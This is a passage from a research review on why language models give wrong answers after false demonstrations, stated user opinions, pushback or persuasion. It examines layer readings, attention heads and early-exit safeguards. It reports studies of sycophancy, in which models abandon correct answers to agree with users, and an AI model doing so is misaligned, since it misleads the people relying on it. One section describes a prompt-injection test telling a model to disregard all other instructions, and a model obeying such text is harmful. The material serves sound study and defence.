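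That is only a correlation, so the researchers used the toy dataset alone to select the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores, about 1% of its heads, and set their outputs to zero. Across the 14 real datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by an average of 38.9%, and lowered accuracy after correct demonstrations by only about 1.3. Removing five randomly chosen heads barely reduced the gap and sometimes widened it.

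The reduction varied a good deal by label type and dataset. It averaged 31% with random labels and 15% with half-correct labels. On SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs that tests inference, removing the five heads widened the gap for half-correct labels by about 20%. Some of the percentages are hard to interpret because the gaps are small. On the paraphrase dataset MRPC with random labels, removing the chosen heads closed 116% of the gap, but removing the random heads closed 47%.

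To test whether the five heads promote the false labels they attend to, Halawi and colleagues applied the final normalisation and the unembedding to each head's output by itself. They then measured how much more the head raised the permuted label's logit than the correct label's. On the toy dataset, this difference averaged 6.5 for the five heads, compared with −0.04 for 100 random sets of five heads, with a standard deviation of 0.41. This is good evidence that the heads push towards the false label. It doesn't measure how far they move the model's final scores, because the normalisation rescales each head's output to a standard size, however small it was.

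More than half of the gap remains after the five heads are removed. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the responsible components. Alternatively, setting the heads' outputs to zero, instead of to their averages, may itself have lowered accuracy. On the toy dataset, removing 15, 35 or 75 heads helped more than removing five.

Copying heads are also useful, which limits this approach as a repair. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing 1% of induction heads substantially reduces a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. It is unclear how to reconcile this with the small drop in performance that Halawi and colleagues found for GPT-J. The two studies select heads differently, and heads chosen for class matching on a toy dataset may matter less for learning from correct examples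 than heads chosen for matching exact patterns.

### Has the model only learned new labels?

One could object that the misleading prompts contain nothing false. If a prompt consistently labels good reviews "negative", its examples define a task in which "negative" is the right label for them, so a model that answers "negative" has learned the task.

Halawi and colleagues tested a version of this objection. They reasoned that if GPT-J treats the permuted labels as arbitrary symbols, its layer readings should look the same when the labels really are arbitrary. They repeated the experiment on SST-2 with "Positive" and "Negative" replaced by "A" and "B". After false demonstrations, stopping early gave better-than-chance accuracy with the words but not with the letters. In both cases, stopping early was more accurate than running the full model.

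The mid-layer advantage therefore depends on what the label words mean. GPT-J can connect an enthusiastic review with "positive" without the examples, but nothing outside the examples connects such a review with "A". This is good evidence that the model does not treat the permuted labels as arbitrary from the start.

But the control doesn't show what the late layers are doing. Nothing in the lettered prompt determines which letter stands for a good review, so the "false" demonstrations are as legitimate as the "correct" ones. If the mid-layer readings are no better than chance there and the final answers are worse still, the late layers are pushing accuracy below chance. The natural explanation is that they have picked up the mapping in the demonstrations, and they may do the same when the labels are words. The middle layers would then classify by the ordinary meaning of the words, and the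 late layers would apply the user's rule. This would fit the readings and involve no dishonesty.

Random labels are better evidence against the relabelling objection because they follow no rule. Halawi and colleagues found that stopping early improved accuracy with random labels too, so learning a new rule can't be the whole explanation. Copying labels from similar examples, right or wrong, would account for both cases.

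Studies that measure only behaviour disagree about how thoroughly models of this size learn a flipped mapping. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 79.3% accuracy with eight correct demonstrations and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. On the two sentiment datasets, about half of its answers matched the flipped labels, whereas a model that had fully learned the flipped mapping would have matched nearly all of them. Krishna Kumar also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. Those labels always differ in a two-way task, so the rate is zero whatever the model does.

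By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels from examples on one family of tasks, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The number of examples, the task and the scoring method may all contribute to the difference. GPT-J's near-chance final accuracy with 40 demonstrations suggests that it follows the demonstrated mapping on some inputs and the ordinary meaning of the labels on others.

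### Stopping early when the examples are correct

Halawi and colleagues also report that, even with correct demonstrations, stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on a majority of datasets across all their models. This is more direct evidence against the override view. They call the result surprising and suggest that the training objective, predicting text, may not match the classification task very well.

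The override view gives no reason to expect this. If late layers often do some harm whatever the prompt, part of the benefit of stopping early after false demonstrations does not come from their being false. A fairer estimate of the part that does would subtract the change that the same cut produces after correct demonstrations. Using the averages in the table, this leaves 11.8 points for GPT-J, 3.2 for GPT2-XL and 0.4 for GPT-NeoX.

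GPT-J's late layers therefore seem to do something specific to misleading prompts, which the ordinary-processing view doesn't predict by itself. GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, shows almost no such effect on average. The full model scores 61.7% after correct labels and 45.2% after permuted ones, but 16.1 points of that 16.5-point gap are already present at layer 32, where the cut is made. The cut may come too late in this model, or the false demonstrations may affect it mainly by preventing a better answer from forming, which would be closer to redirected retrieval.

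### Other lenses and newer models

The logit lens works poorly on some models, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with their tuned lens on three of them: BLOOM-560M, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B. The results were similar. After false demonstrations, calibrated accuracy peaked about 40% to 45% of the way through the layers and fell to chance at the end. The tuned lens has no information about which answers are true, so these results make it less likely that the pattern is an artefact of the cruder logit lens. However, all three models are small and older than Llama-2.

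As of October 2026, there appears to be no layer-by-layer repeat of the original design on a model released in 2025 or 2026, but researchers have published related work on newer models. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and LayerSkip versions of both, which had extra training to make their intermediate layers produce usable answers. They found the mid-layer peak after false demonstrations on all eight of their classification tasks. Their plots of this come from the LayerSkip version of Llama-3-8B, and its extra training makes them weaker evidence about ordinary models.

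Their prompts do help with the relabelling objection. To prevent the models from relying on memorised datasets, Wynn and colleagues replaced the real labels with arbitrary words and defined them in the instructions. For example, "river" might stand for world news and "stone" for sport. False demonstrations then contradict an explicit rule, which the lettered prompts given to GPT-J lacked. A model that follows the demonstrations is therefore disregarding an instruction, although one could still argue about whether the examples or the instruction better reflect what the user wants.

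*In-Context Fixation* comes closest to a replication with newer models, though its design is different. All eight demonstrations carry the same label, which is wrong for the test item. For example, a prompt might contain eight examples labelled "cat" and then describe a dog. Across six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the animal task was 0% to 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. The paper reports only behavioural results for its newest models, from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, and its layer readings come from Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B.

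In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the correct answer led in nearly 100% of the readings at layers 9 to 11 under both the misleading and the balanced prompt. By layer 14 it led in none of the readings under the misleading prompt, and its share under the balanced prompt ended at 49%. *In-Context Fixation* bases its "encode-then-override" account largely on these readings.

The balanced prompt gives a reason for doubt, because accuracy also falls there from nearly 100% to about chance, even though its demonstrations are not misleading. The accuracy figure covers only items whose correct answer is "dog" and uses no calibration. If the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B favour the token "dog" whatever the description, they would score 100% on these items without working out the answer. The paper argues that any bias in the lens affects both prompts equally. This supports the claim that the two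 prompts differ in the late layers, but doesn't show that either reading reflects a real answer. Readings on "cat" items, or calibrated accuracy, would be more informative.

The paper also has causal evidence. In Pythia-1B, copying the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 from a run with correct labels into the misleading run raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the run with correct labels. The copied outputs may already carry the right answer, so the result is consistent with both override and redirected retrieval. Zeroing two of the heads that promoted the wrong label did not reduce the error, whereas removing five heads in GPT-J helped substantially.

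Another of its experiments labeled each demonstration with one of five nonsense words, such as "foo" or "vex". Four models placed 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words together and less than 0.2% on the correct answer. These prompts contain no single wrong label to copy, which bears on what false induction heads can explain. The models seem to restrict their answers to words that have appeared in the label position. A model that labels a dog "vex" has more plausibly inferred which words the answer may contain than asserted something false about dogs, and a model that labels a good review "negative" may be doing much the same.

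Model size may matter more than the original results suggested. Pandey applied the logit lens to prompts in which a user states a false belief. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the signal that separates honest from agreeable answers peaked before the last layer and then weakened, but in Llama-3.1-70B it kept growing until the final layer. This evidence is indirect because the prompts contain a user's belief instead of false examples, but no one seems to have tested false examples layer by layer in a model of that size.

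### Detecting attacks from the layer readings

If misleading text changes how a provisional answer develops, a program might detect the text from the layer readings. Belrose and colleagues tested this on prompt injection, an attack in which someone adds text to the input to make a model ignore its instructions. They gave Pythia-12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to disregard all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they used the tuned lens to read the log-probability of every possible answer at every layer. They then trained two standard outlier detectors on the readings from normal prompts only.

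The results are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of normal from injected prompts. The better of the two detectors scored 1.00 on five tasks. The attack worked very well on these tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it reduced accuracy from 67.1% to 0%. The better detector scored 0.73 on the easier of two sets of school science questions and only 0.64 on SciQ, another science set. The same detectors did worse on most tasks when they used logit lens readings.

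A simpler method did about as well without reading any answers. It measures how far the state at one middle layer is from the states that normal prompts produce. Like the tuned-lens detectors, it scored 1.00 on the five easy tasks. It beat them on two others, by 1.00 to 0.74 on one of them, and did clearly worse on only one, the harder school science set. An unusual state in the middle of the model is evidently enough to detect an attack, so the tuned-lens detectors' success is not evidence that the model formed the correct answer and lost it.

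In a preliminary experiment more relevant to this question, Halawi and colleagues added an instruction to output "NONE" to GPT-NeoX's prompts on eight tasks. Stopping at layer 20 gave better accuracy than running the whole model, and sometimes better accuracy than the model had with no demonstrations. But a model that outputs "NONE" here is following an instruction, which is different from asserting that "NONE" is the correct answer.

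### Early exit as a safeguard

The simplest remedy is to stop every model at a fixed layer, as Halawi and colleagues did, but this loses whatever the late layers contribute on good prompts. Wynn and colleagues let the stopping layer depend on the prompt. At each layer, their system computes the probability of the leading label and stops as soon as it exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. If no layer's probability exceeds $\lambda$, the system answers the question without the demonstrations. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the system would continue if the leading probability were 0.6 at layer 18 and stop if it were 0.85 at layer 20.

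They choose the threshold with a loss that compares two answers from the same model:

$$\ell_c = \ell(\text{early-exit answer with the demonstrations}) - \ell(\text{full-model answer without them})$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The difference, used as the loss, is 1 if the demonstrations turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if they turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 otherwise. The Learn then Test procedure uses labelled prompts to find a threshold that keeps the average loss below a chosen limit $\epsilon$ with high probability. The usual version requires losses between 0 and 1, so earlier work counted negative losses as zero, which ignores the cases where the demonstrations helped. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss and the limit together, so a limit of 0.05 becomes $(0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.525$.

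In their tests, the average loss stayed within the limit on all models and tasks. At a limit of 0.05, the rescaled version ran 53% fewer layers on average than the version that counts negative losses as zero. On most datasets, they also found thresholds that lost no more than 5% of the accuracy gained from correct demonstrations and still beat the full model when the demonstrations were false.

The method does not depend on the override view being right, because it uses the model without demonstrations as the standard of comparison and its fallback answer never uses the misleading text. In the first half of the layers, the models often gave wrong answers high confidence, so Wynn and colleagues allow exits only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. On several datasets, the models did at least as well with no demonstrations as with correct ones, which Wynn and colleagues attribute to the models having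 memorised the data during training. For such tasks, leaving out the examples would be a simpler remedy than reading any layers.

The guarantee also holds only on average, for prompts drawn from the same mixture as the labelled set. If half the prompts have correct demonstrations and half have false ones, good results on the correct half can offset losses on the false half, so the loss on prompts with false demonstrations can exceed the limit. An attacker who sends only misleading prompts changes the mixture, so the guarantee no longer applies.

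## User opinions and pushback: was the correct answer ever formed?

False demonstrations mislead a model through a pattern of labels, but a user can mislead it with one sentence, such as "I believe the right answer is B". After false demonstrations, GPT-J's middle-layer readings were more accurate than its final answers, so the later layers lost some correct answers. When a user states a wrong opinion, however, most experiments find no correct answer in the middle layers.

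### A wrong opinion before the question

Wang and colleagues tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters each. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMoE had extra training to follow instructions, and Pythia-6.9B, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B did not. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions on 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the researchers added a statement that the user believed a wrong option, chosen at random. The models gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%.

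These rates cover all questions, including those a model would have got wrong anyway. A model that guessed at random would agree with the user on a quarter of the questions. The rates show that a user's opinion alone has a large effect, but they don't measure how often a model abandons an answer it knows.

To find out when the user's option takes over, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer and rescaled the four options' logits into a "decision score":

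$$\text{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

Here $l_x$ is the lens's logit for option $x$, and the minimum and maximum are over the four options. The option with the highest logit always scores 1 and the one with the lowest always scores 0, however small the gap between them, so the score is a poor measure of how strong a preference is.

In the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the correct option and the user's option had similar scores whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. Around layers 16 to 19, the correct option began to score higher if the prompt contained no opinion, while the user's option began to score higher if it did. The opinion's influence was dominant by about layer 19. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar shift around layer 22.

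These readings support Wang and colleagues' remark that the model never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer when the user states an opinion. The remark conflicts with their title, *When Truth Is Overridden*, because a preference must form before it can be overridden. The readings fit redirected retrieval better than overriding.

### Patching the last layer

Wang and colleagues also tried to show that the late layers cause the agreement. They compared the lens's next-token distributions with and without the opinion at each layer, then did activation patching at the layer where the two differed most, which was layer 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 in Qwen2.5-7B. Copying Llama's state from a run without the opinion into a run with it reduced agreement with the user by 36%. Copying in the opposite direction raised agreement to 47%.

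But Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, so copying the state at the answer position that late amounts to copying the answer, which would work whichever explanation is true. Layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, has nearly the same problem.

The numbers look like those of a copied answer. When users claimed some level of expertise along with their opinion, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with them 46% to 49% of the time, so replaying such a run would give about 47%. Copying can also explain the drop. If the model gets a third of the questions wrong without an opinion and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, its answers would match the user's option 11% of the time by chance, which is 36 percentage points below 47%.

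Chen and colleagues patched each layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B models in turn to find the earliest layer that matters.

### Opinion registration comes before answer retrieval

The researchers started with 2,476 MMLU questions on science, medicine and engineering, and kept only those on which a model clearly had standing knowledge. The model had to answer correctly when the user gave no opinion, and still choose the correct answer when they swapped the letters or the texts of two options. It also had to switch to a wrong option when the user endorsed that option. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32.8% of the questions that met the other requirements also met this last one.

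Each question appears in several versions. In the plain run, the correct answer, helium, is option D, and the model answers D. In the opinion run, the user says they believe the answer is B, hydrogen, and the model answers B. In the label-swapped run, the user gives no opinion, but helium and hydrogen swap letters, so the model correctly answers B. The model answers B in both of the last two runs but is wrong only in the opinion run, so comparing them separates the effect of the opinion from how the model normally finds an answer.

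In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens gave each of the four letters a probability close to 0.25 up to layer 16 (Chen and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 31). From layer 17, the probability of the correct letter rose in the plain run, and the probability of the user's letter rose in the opinion run. The correct letter therefore had no early lead in either run.

The lens detects only information that already resembles an output token, so they also used patching. At each layer they copied the last position's state from the plain run into one of the other runs and measured how much of the plain answer's lead came back:

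$$\bar{\Delta}(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

$\Delta$ is the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the target run's answer, where the target run is the one that receives the patch. In an example with invented numbers, D's logit is 4 above B's in the plain run and 2 below it in the opinion run. If D's logit is 1 above B's after the patch, the measure is $(1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5$, so the patch has restored half of the difference.

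In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from there on. In the earlier layers, the last position holds no answer letter, so replacing its state doesn't stop the model from later finding the right letter in the prompt. In the opinion run, patching began to restore the correct answer around layer 12, so something that leads to the user's answer is present at the last position about five layers before the lens shows any answer. This gap is the paper's evidence that the model registers the user's opinion before it retrieves an answer.

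Removing the signal at layer 14, for example, led the model to retrieve helium, at least in part. This was possible only because the rest of the prompt's states still contained the information needed for retrieval. The opinion had not destroyed that information, but the model did not use it in the unpatched run.

The label-swapped control can detect an answer letter at the last position, but not an answer stored as a substance. If the state at layer 14 already contained "helium", copying it from the plain run into the label-swapped run would bring in an answer that is correct in both, so the measure would stay at zero. A lens restricted to the four letters would also miss it. The experiment therefore shows that the model had not settled on a letter. It provides no evidence that the model had settled on the substance, but does not rule it out.

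Averaging does not seem to explain the result. In the label-swapped runs, no individual question recovered half of the difference before layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 in Mistral-7B, or layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B.

### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

Patching attention heads one at a time separated an early group, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, from a late group, which they call answer-retrieval heads. The early heads mattered in the opinion run, but their effects there correlated only weakly (0.26) with their effects in the label-swapped run. The late heads mattered in both runs, with a correlation of 0.85. Probe results were consistent with this split. In the opinion run, the outputs of the early heads strongly encoded the user's answer and did not strongly encode the correct one. The late heads encoded the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in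 the opinion run.

| Model | Agreement with the user after patching opinion heads (100% before) | Largest gain in opinion-run accuracy from ablating one head | Largest loss in plain-run accuracy from ablating one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8% | 5.3% |

Agreement with the user starts at 100% because the screening kept only questions where the model adopted the user's opinion. Very few heads carry the opinion in Llama-3.1-8B, while more heads carry it in the other two models. Patching a head from the plain run replaces only what the opinion changed, but ablation removes everything the head does, so a head can carry much of the opinion and still be a poor choice for ablation.

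The original prompts could let these heads simply copy a letter, because the user writes "I believe the answer is (B)" and the prompt ends with "I believe the answer is (" for the model to complete. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the patching on TriviaQA, whose free-form trivia questions have no answer letters, using the model's own next-best guess as the user's wrong answer. Eight of Llama's ten most important early heads were the same as before. Eight of ten were also the same when the user stated the opinion in a second turn, and when the user only described the answer, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars".

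None of the ten heads behaved like an induction head. False demonstrations and stated opinions therefore appear to affect the model through different components, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

The opinion heads also seem not to contain the answer itself. Chen and colleagues copied head outputs between unrelated trivia questions and measured how far the first question's wrong answer rose in the second. Copying the output of an answer-retrieval head raised it substantially, while copying that of an opinion head had about a fifth of the effect. The opinion heads apparently write something more like a pointer to the option the user named, which means little in a prompt without that option. The retrieval heads later use the pointer to find an answer.

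Training a model to follow instructions does not create this mechanism. The base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B share seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. But the average effect of the ten strongest early heads was more than twice as large after instruction training (0.116 against 0.051), while that of the late heads hardly changed. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo also find the susceptibility in base models when several AI agents pass answers to each other. They trace the damage to attention in layers 14 to 18, with a negligible contribution from MLP blocks. They conclude that alignment training partly reduces the problem, whereas the comparison by Chen and colleagues suggests that it strengthens the opinion signal. The first finding concerns messages between agents and the second a single assertion in the prompt,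 so they could both be right.

### When the user only asks "Are you sure?"

A user can also express doubt without proposing another answer. When a model's first answer was correct, Chen and colleagues had the user reply, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer on 38.6% of the questions, Mistral-7B on 10.7% and Gemma-2-9B on 0.8%. That left only 12 examples from Gemma, too few to analyse.

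In Llama-3.1-8B, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Some heads that had worked against agreement when the user named an answer now contributed to the reversal. Several of these encoded the original correct answer during the second turn, so Chen and colleagues inferred that the heads suppress it.

However, the heads can read the correct answer in the model's previous turn, so finding it in their outputs doesn't show that the model worked it out again from what it knows. The heads might also suppress whatever the model said before, right or wrong. The experiment can't rule this out because it includes only conversations with a correct first answer. Repeating it with wrong first answers would help show whether the heads respond to the truth or just to the model's earlier reply.

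Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of pushback in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models gave free-form answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, and a second language model graded them. With Gemma-3-4B, 31% of answers stayed correct after the user expressed doubt, 21% went from correct to incorrect, 11% went from incorrect to correct, and 36% stayed incorrect. The model therefore changed about 40% of its correct answers to incorrect ones and corrected about 23% of its incorrect ones. The lower figure doesn't mean that the model was less likely to change an incorrect answer, because a free-form answer can change and still be incorrect.

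Genadi and colleagues trained probes to distinguish cases where the model reversed its answer from cases where it kept it. Probes on the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. The examples of reversals in their data open with phrases such as "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", so a probe that reads activations from the reply could score well by detecting an apology.

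Their interventions are more informative. They used the direction each probe had learned to shift the outputs of the best-scoring attention heads away from reversal. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct after the pushback.

| Model | No intervention | Instruction to stay truthful | Shifted attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.2 | 48.2 | 49.3 |

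The head intervention barely changed the accuracy of first answers in either model. The same method did little when applied to the MLP blocks, even though the probes there were also very accurate. In Llama-3.2-3B, a sentence in the prompt worked nearly as well as the intervention. The heads that mattered attended particularly to the user's words of doubt, and the direction had little overlap with directions that earlier research had linked to truthful answers. This suggests that resisting doubt and having the facts right depend on partly separate mechanisms, so a model can reverse its answer without any change in its factual knowledge.

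### Persuasive passages

An argument gives a model more reason to change its answer than a bare opinion does. Sun and colleagues tested models on 489 factual questions with nine passages each, three appealing to logic, three to credibility and three to emotion. The prompts told the models to put factual accuracy above agreeing with the user. The passages still turned correct answers into wrong ones in 34% of cases for Gemma-3-12B, 47% for Llama-3-8B, 54% for Qwen3-4B and 63% for OLMo-2-7B.

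In Llama-3-8B, most of the effect passes through a single head in layer 17, the layer where answer retrieval begins in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. When Sun and colleagues replaced this head's output with its output from a run without the passage, the probability of the correct answer rose by 47 points on average. Doing the same to the next most important head raised it by 12. Qwen3-4B relies on two such heads. Replacing the output of one raised the probability by 28 or 36 points, depending on the head, and replacing both raised it by 80.

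A clean output from this head already contains the correct answer, so restoring it would help under any of the explanations. In a more revealing version of the test, the researchers restored only the head's attention weights and let it copy whatever it then attended to in the persuaded run. The correct answer's probability rose by 42 points, nearly as much as when they restored the head's whole output. The head can still copy the correct option under persuasion, but its attention has moved to another one.

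The readings around this head also show no gradual loss of the correct answer. Before layer 17, states at the last position show little sign of which option the model will choose. The head's output then falls into one of four clusters, one per option. Successful persuasion moves the output from the correct option's cluster to the cluster for the option the passage supports, with no sign of steady drift between them.

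Sun and colleagues trained classifiers that distinguished the correct option from the one the passage argues for with 81% to 90% accuracy on new questions. The model may still represent which option is correct, but the classifiers are weaker evidence of this than their accuracy suggests. Every comparison was between these two options, so a classifier could succeed by identifying the one the passage argues for, without any information about which is true.

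The trained correction to the heads' attention is better evidence. On questions left out of its training, it raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy under persuasion from 49% to 90%. Steering attention away from the passage's option would still leave three options. To pick the correct one so often, the heads must receive something that distinguishes it from the other two. The correction also raised accuracy by 8.5 to 45.2 points on kinds of appeal left out of its training.

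### Does a physician's hint erase the correct answer?

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* that a wrong hint from an authority erases the correct answer from the model's internal states, which is a stronger claim than redirection. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B questions from US medical licensing exams, followed by a hint such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B". In other versions, they attributed the same wrong answer to a chief medical resident, a third-year student or a first-year student.

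With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. Hints from less senior speakers lowered it less. The size of the fall is uncertain because Joswin and colleagues describe these as questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, which would make the baseline 100%, but they report a baseline of roughly 60%.

In logit lens readings, the hinted letter stayed ahead of the correct one by at least 0.05 in probability from layer 17 onward in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B. Before these layers, the hint made no visible difference to the readings.

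The first two numbers match Chen and colleagues' finding that, in plain runs, the correct letter's probability first exceeds 0.4 at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B. The question sets differ, but the match suggests that the hinted letter takes the lead at the layer where a letter first becomes readable. If so, the physician's hint determines which letter the model retrieves, and there was no earlier letter to erase.

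The main evidence for erasure comes from probes. Joswin and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct letter on runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with a hint. On questions where Gemma-2-9B followed the physician's hint, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after layer 28, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing.

A score so far below chance means the probe reliably picks some other letter. In late layers, the last position's state strongly encodes the letter the model is about to output. A probe trained on plain runs learns to read that letter, so it reads the physician's choice when the model is about to output it. The probe's result shows which letter the state favours, but the correct letter might still be present in another form.

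Joswin and colleagues argue that the hint cannot have just moved the information, because a more flexible, nonlinear probe also failed to recover it. But that probe was also trained only on runs without a hint, so it could not have learned where a hint might move the information. If a new probe trained on the hinted runs could recover the correct letter, that would show the letter was not erased.

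The fall from 0.9 matters more. If the probe really read the correct letter with that accuracy in the hinted runs just before layer 28, this would be the best evidence in these studies that a correct answer formed and then disappeared. The patching results for Gemma-2-9B count against that interpretation, because before that layer the last position's state had no substantial effect on the letter in plain and label-swapped runs. The two results could both hold, since a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, but then the early letter was not yet driving the model's output.

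Joswin and colleagues also report that erasure increases with the speaker's authority. Part of this gradient may reflect how many questions each speaker flips. In their lens plots, each speaker's curve is an average over the questions that the physician flipped. A first-year student flips few of those, so the student's curve mostly averages questions on which the model kept its answer. The average would then change gradually with authority even if each question flipped either completely or not at all, as the clusters found by Sun and colleagues suggest.

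In a further test, they recorded the difference between the model's states on each question with and without the physician's hint, at the layer where the hinted letter takes over. Adding this difference to the state from the run without a hint flipped 63% to 82% of the answers. Adding the average difference over all questions flipped at most 7%, no more than a random vector did. They conclude that the model has no general signal for trusting a physician. A simpler explanation is that each difference mostly contains the hinted letter, so adding it supplies the answer directly, and averaging over questions with different hinted letters largely cancels the letters out.

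### The dispute over expertise

Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise hardly matters, and concluded that models don't represent it. Joswin and colleagues found the opposite, and attribute the difference to the design of the earlier experiment. Its prompts described general competence rather than recognised positions, and often asked about subjects unrelated to the person's expertise, such as high-school biology for a junior in machine learning. Its users also vouched for themselves, which anyone can do, whereas a medical hint reports a third person's opinion.

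The earlier study's results support the last of these suggestions. Wang and colleagues ran a version in which the user reports someone else's opinion ("A professor of computer science... and they believe..."). The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the wrong opinion.

| Model | "I", beginner | "I", advanced | "They", beginner | "They", advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
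| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE-Instruct | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 51.3 | 58.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 65.0 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 91.2 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.6 |

When the opinion came from someone other than the user, all four instruction-trained models agreed with an expert 6 to 11 points more than with a beginner. The three base models showed no such pattern. So the instruction-trained models respond to expertise, at least when the user isn't claiming it.

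The internal evidence that models ignore expertise also comes from layer 32 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the states for beginners, intermediates and experts overlap. By then the state has been shaped to predict the next token, so we would expect an overlap if the three prompts lead to similar answers. The overlap is little evidence about whether the model represented the speaker's expertise in earlier layers.

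The position of the opinion may account for some of the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, and Joswin and colleagues put the hint after the options. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it increased agreement in all five models tested. But the largest increase was 9.9 points, and the increase in Llama-3-8B was only 2.6. These effects are far too small to explain why accuracy fell to 15% under the physician's hint.

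### What remains of the correct answer

The position of the hint also limits what it could erase. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a hint placed after the options doesn't change the states at the question and options. Whatever the model computed about the options at those positions is still there when it answers, and the hint can affect only what information later positions take from those states.

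An example from Joswin and colleagues supports this. They asked Gemma-2-9B to reason in writing about a diabetic patient who had gone three days without insulin. The model correctly derived that the patient's urine would have a low pH, low bicarbonate and high ammonium, both with and without a physician's wrong hint. With the hint, it then chose the physician's option, which lists high bicarbonate. A single example can't show how common this is, but the medical knowledge was evidently still available in the run with the hint.

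If a belief is information that a model relies on across tasks, the correct answer can be available in the model without the model believing it. One way to test for belief is to ask a related question after the model has agreed with a user's false claim. For example, a model that has just agreed that the element with two protons is hydrogen could be asked for the electric charge of a helium nucleus. If it replies "+2", it is relying on a fact that it has just contradicted. If it changes its reply to fit the user's claim, the change extends beyond its original answer, at least for that conversation. None of these studies includes such a follow-up, so they don't show whether the model still holds a belief that its answer contradicts.

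Chen and colleagues supplied the words "I believe the answer is (", and the model added only a letter. Since the opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice, the letter may reflect the user's view even though the sentence presents it as the model's. The letter readings are also compatible with Pandey's proposal that a model can detect the user's error without retrieving the right answer.

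## How far the layer readings can be trusted

Much of the evidence so far consists of answers read at middle layers, where the model itself never turns its state into words. Researchers use a tool to do that, so a correct answer read at layer 16 may have come from either the model or the tool.

### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. On a sample text, Belrose and colleagues got no sensible predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32, even with nostalgebraist's proposed fix of keeping the model's last layer and skipping only the ones before it. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers. In such a layer, the lens would return "is" for "The capital of France is", and there is little reason to trust how it ranks the possible answers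 below that.

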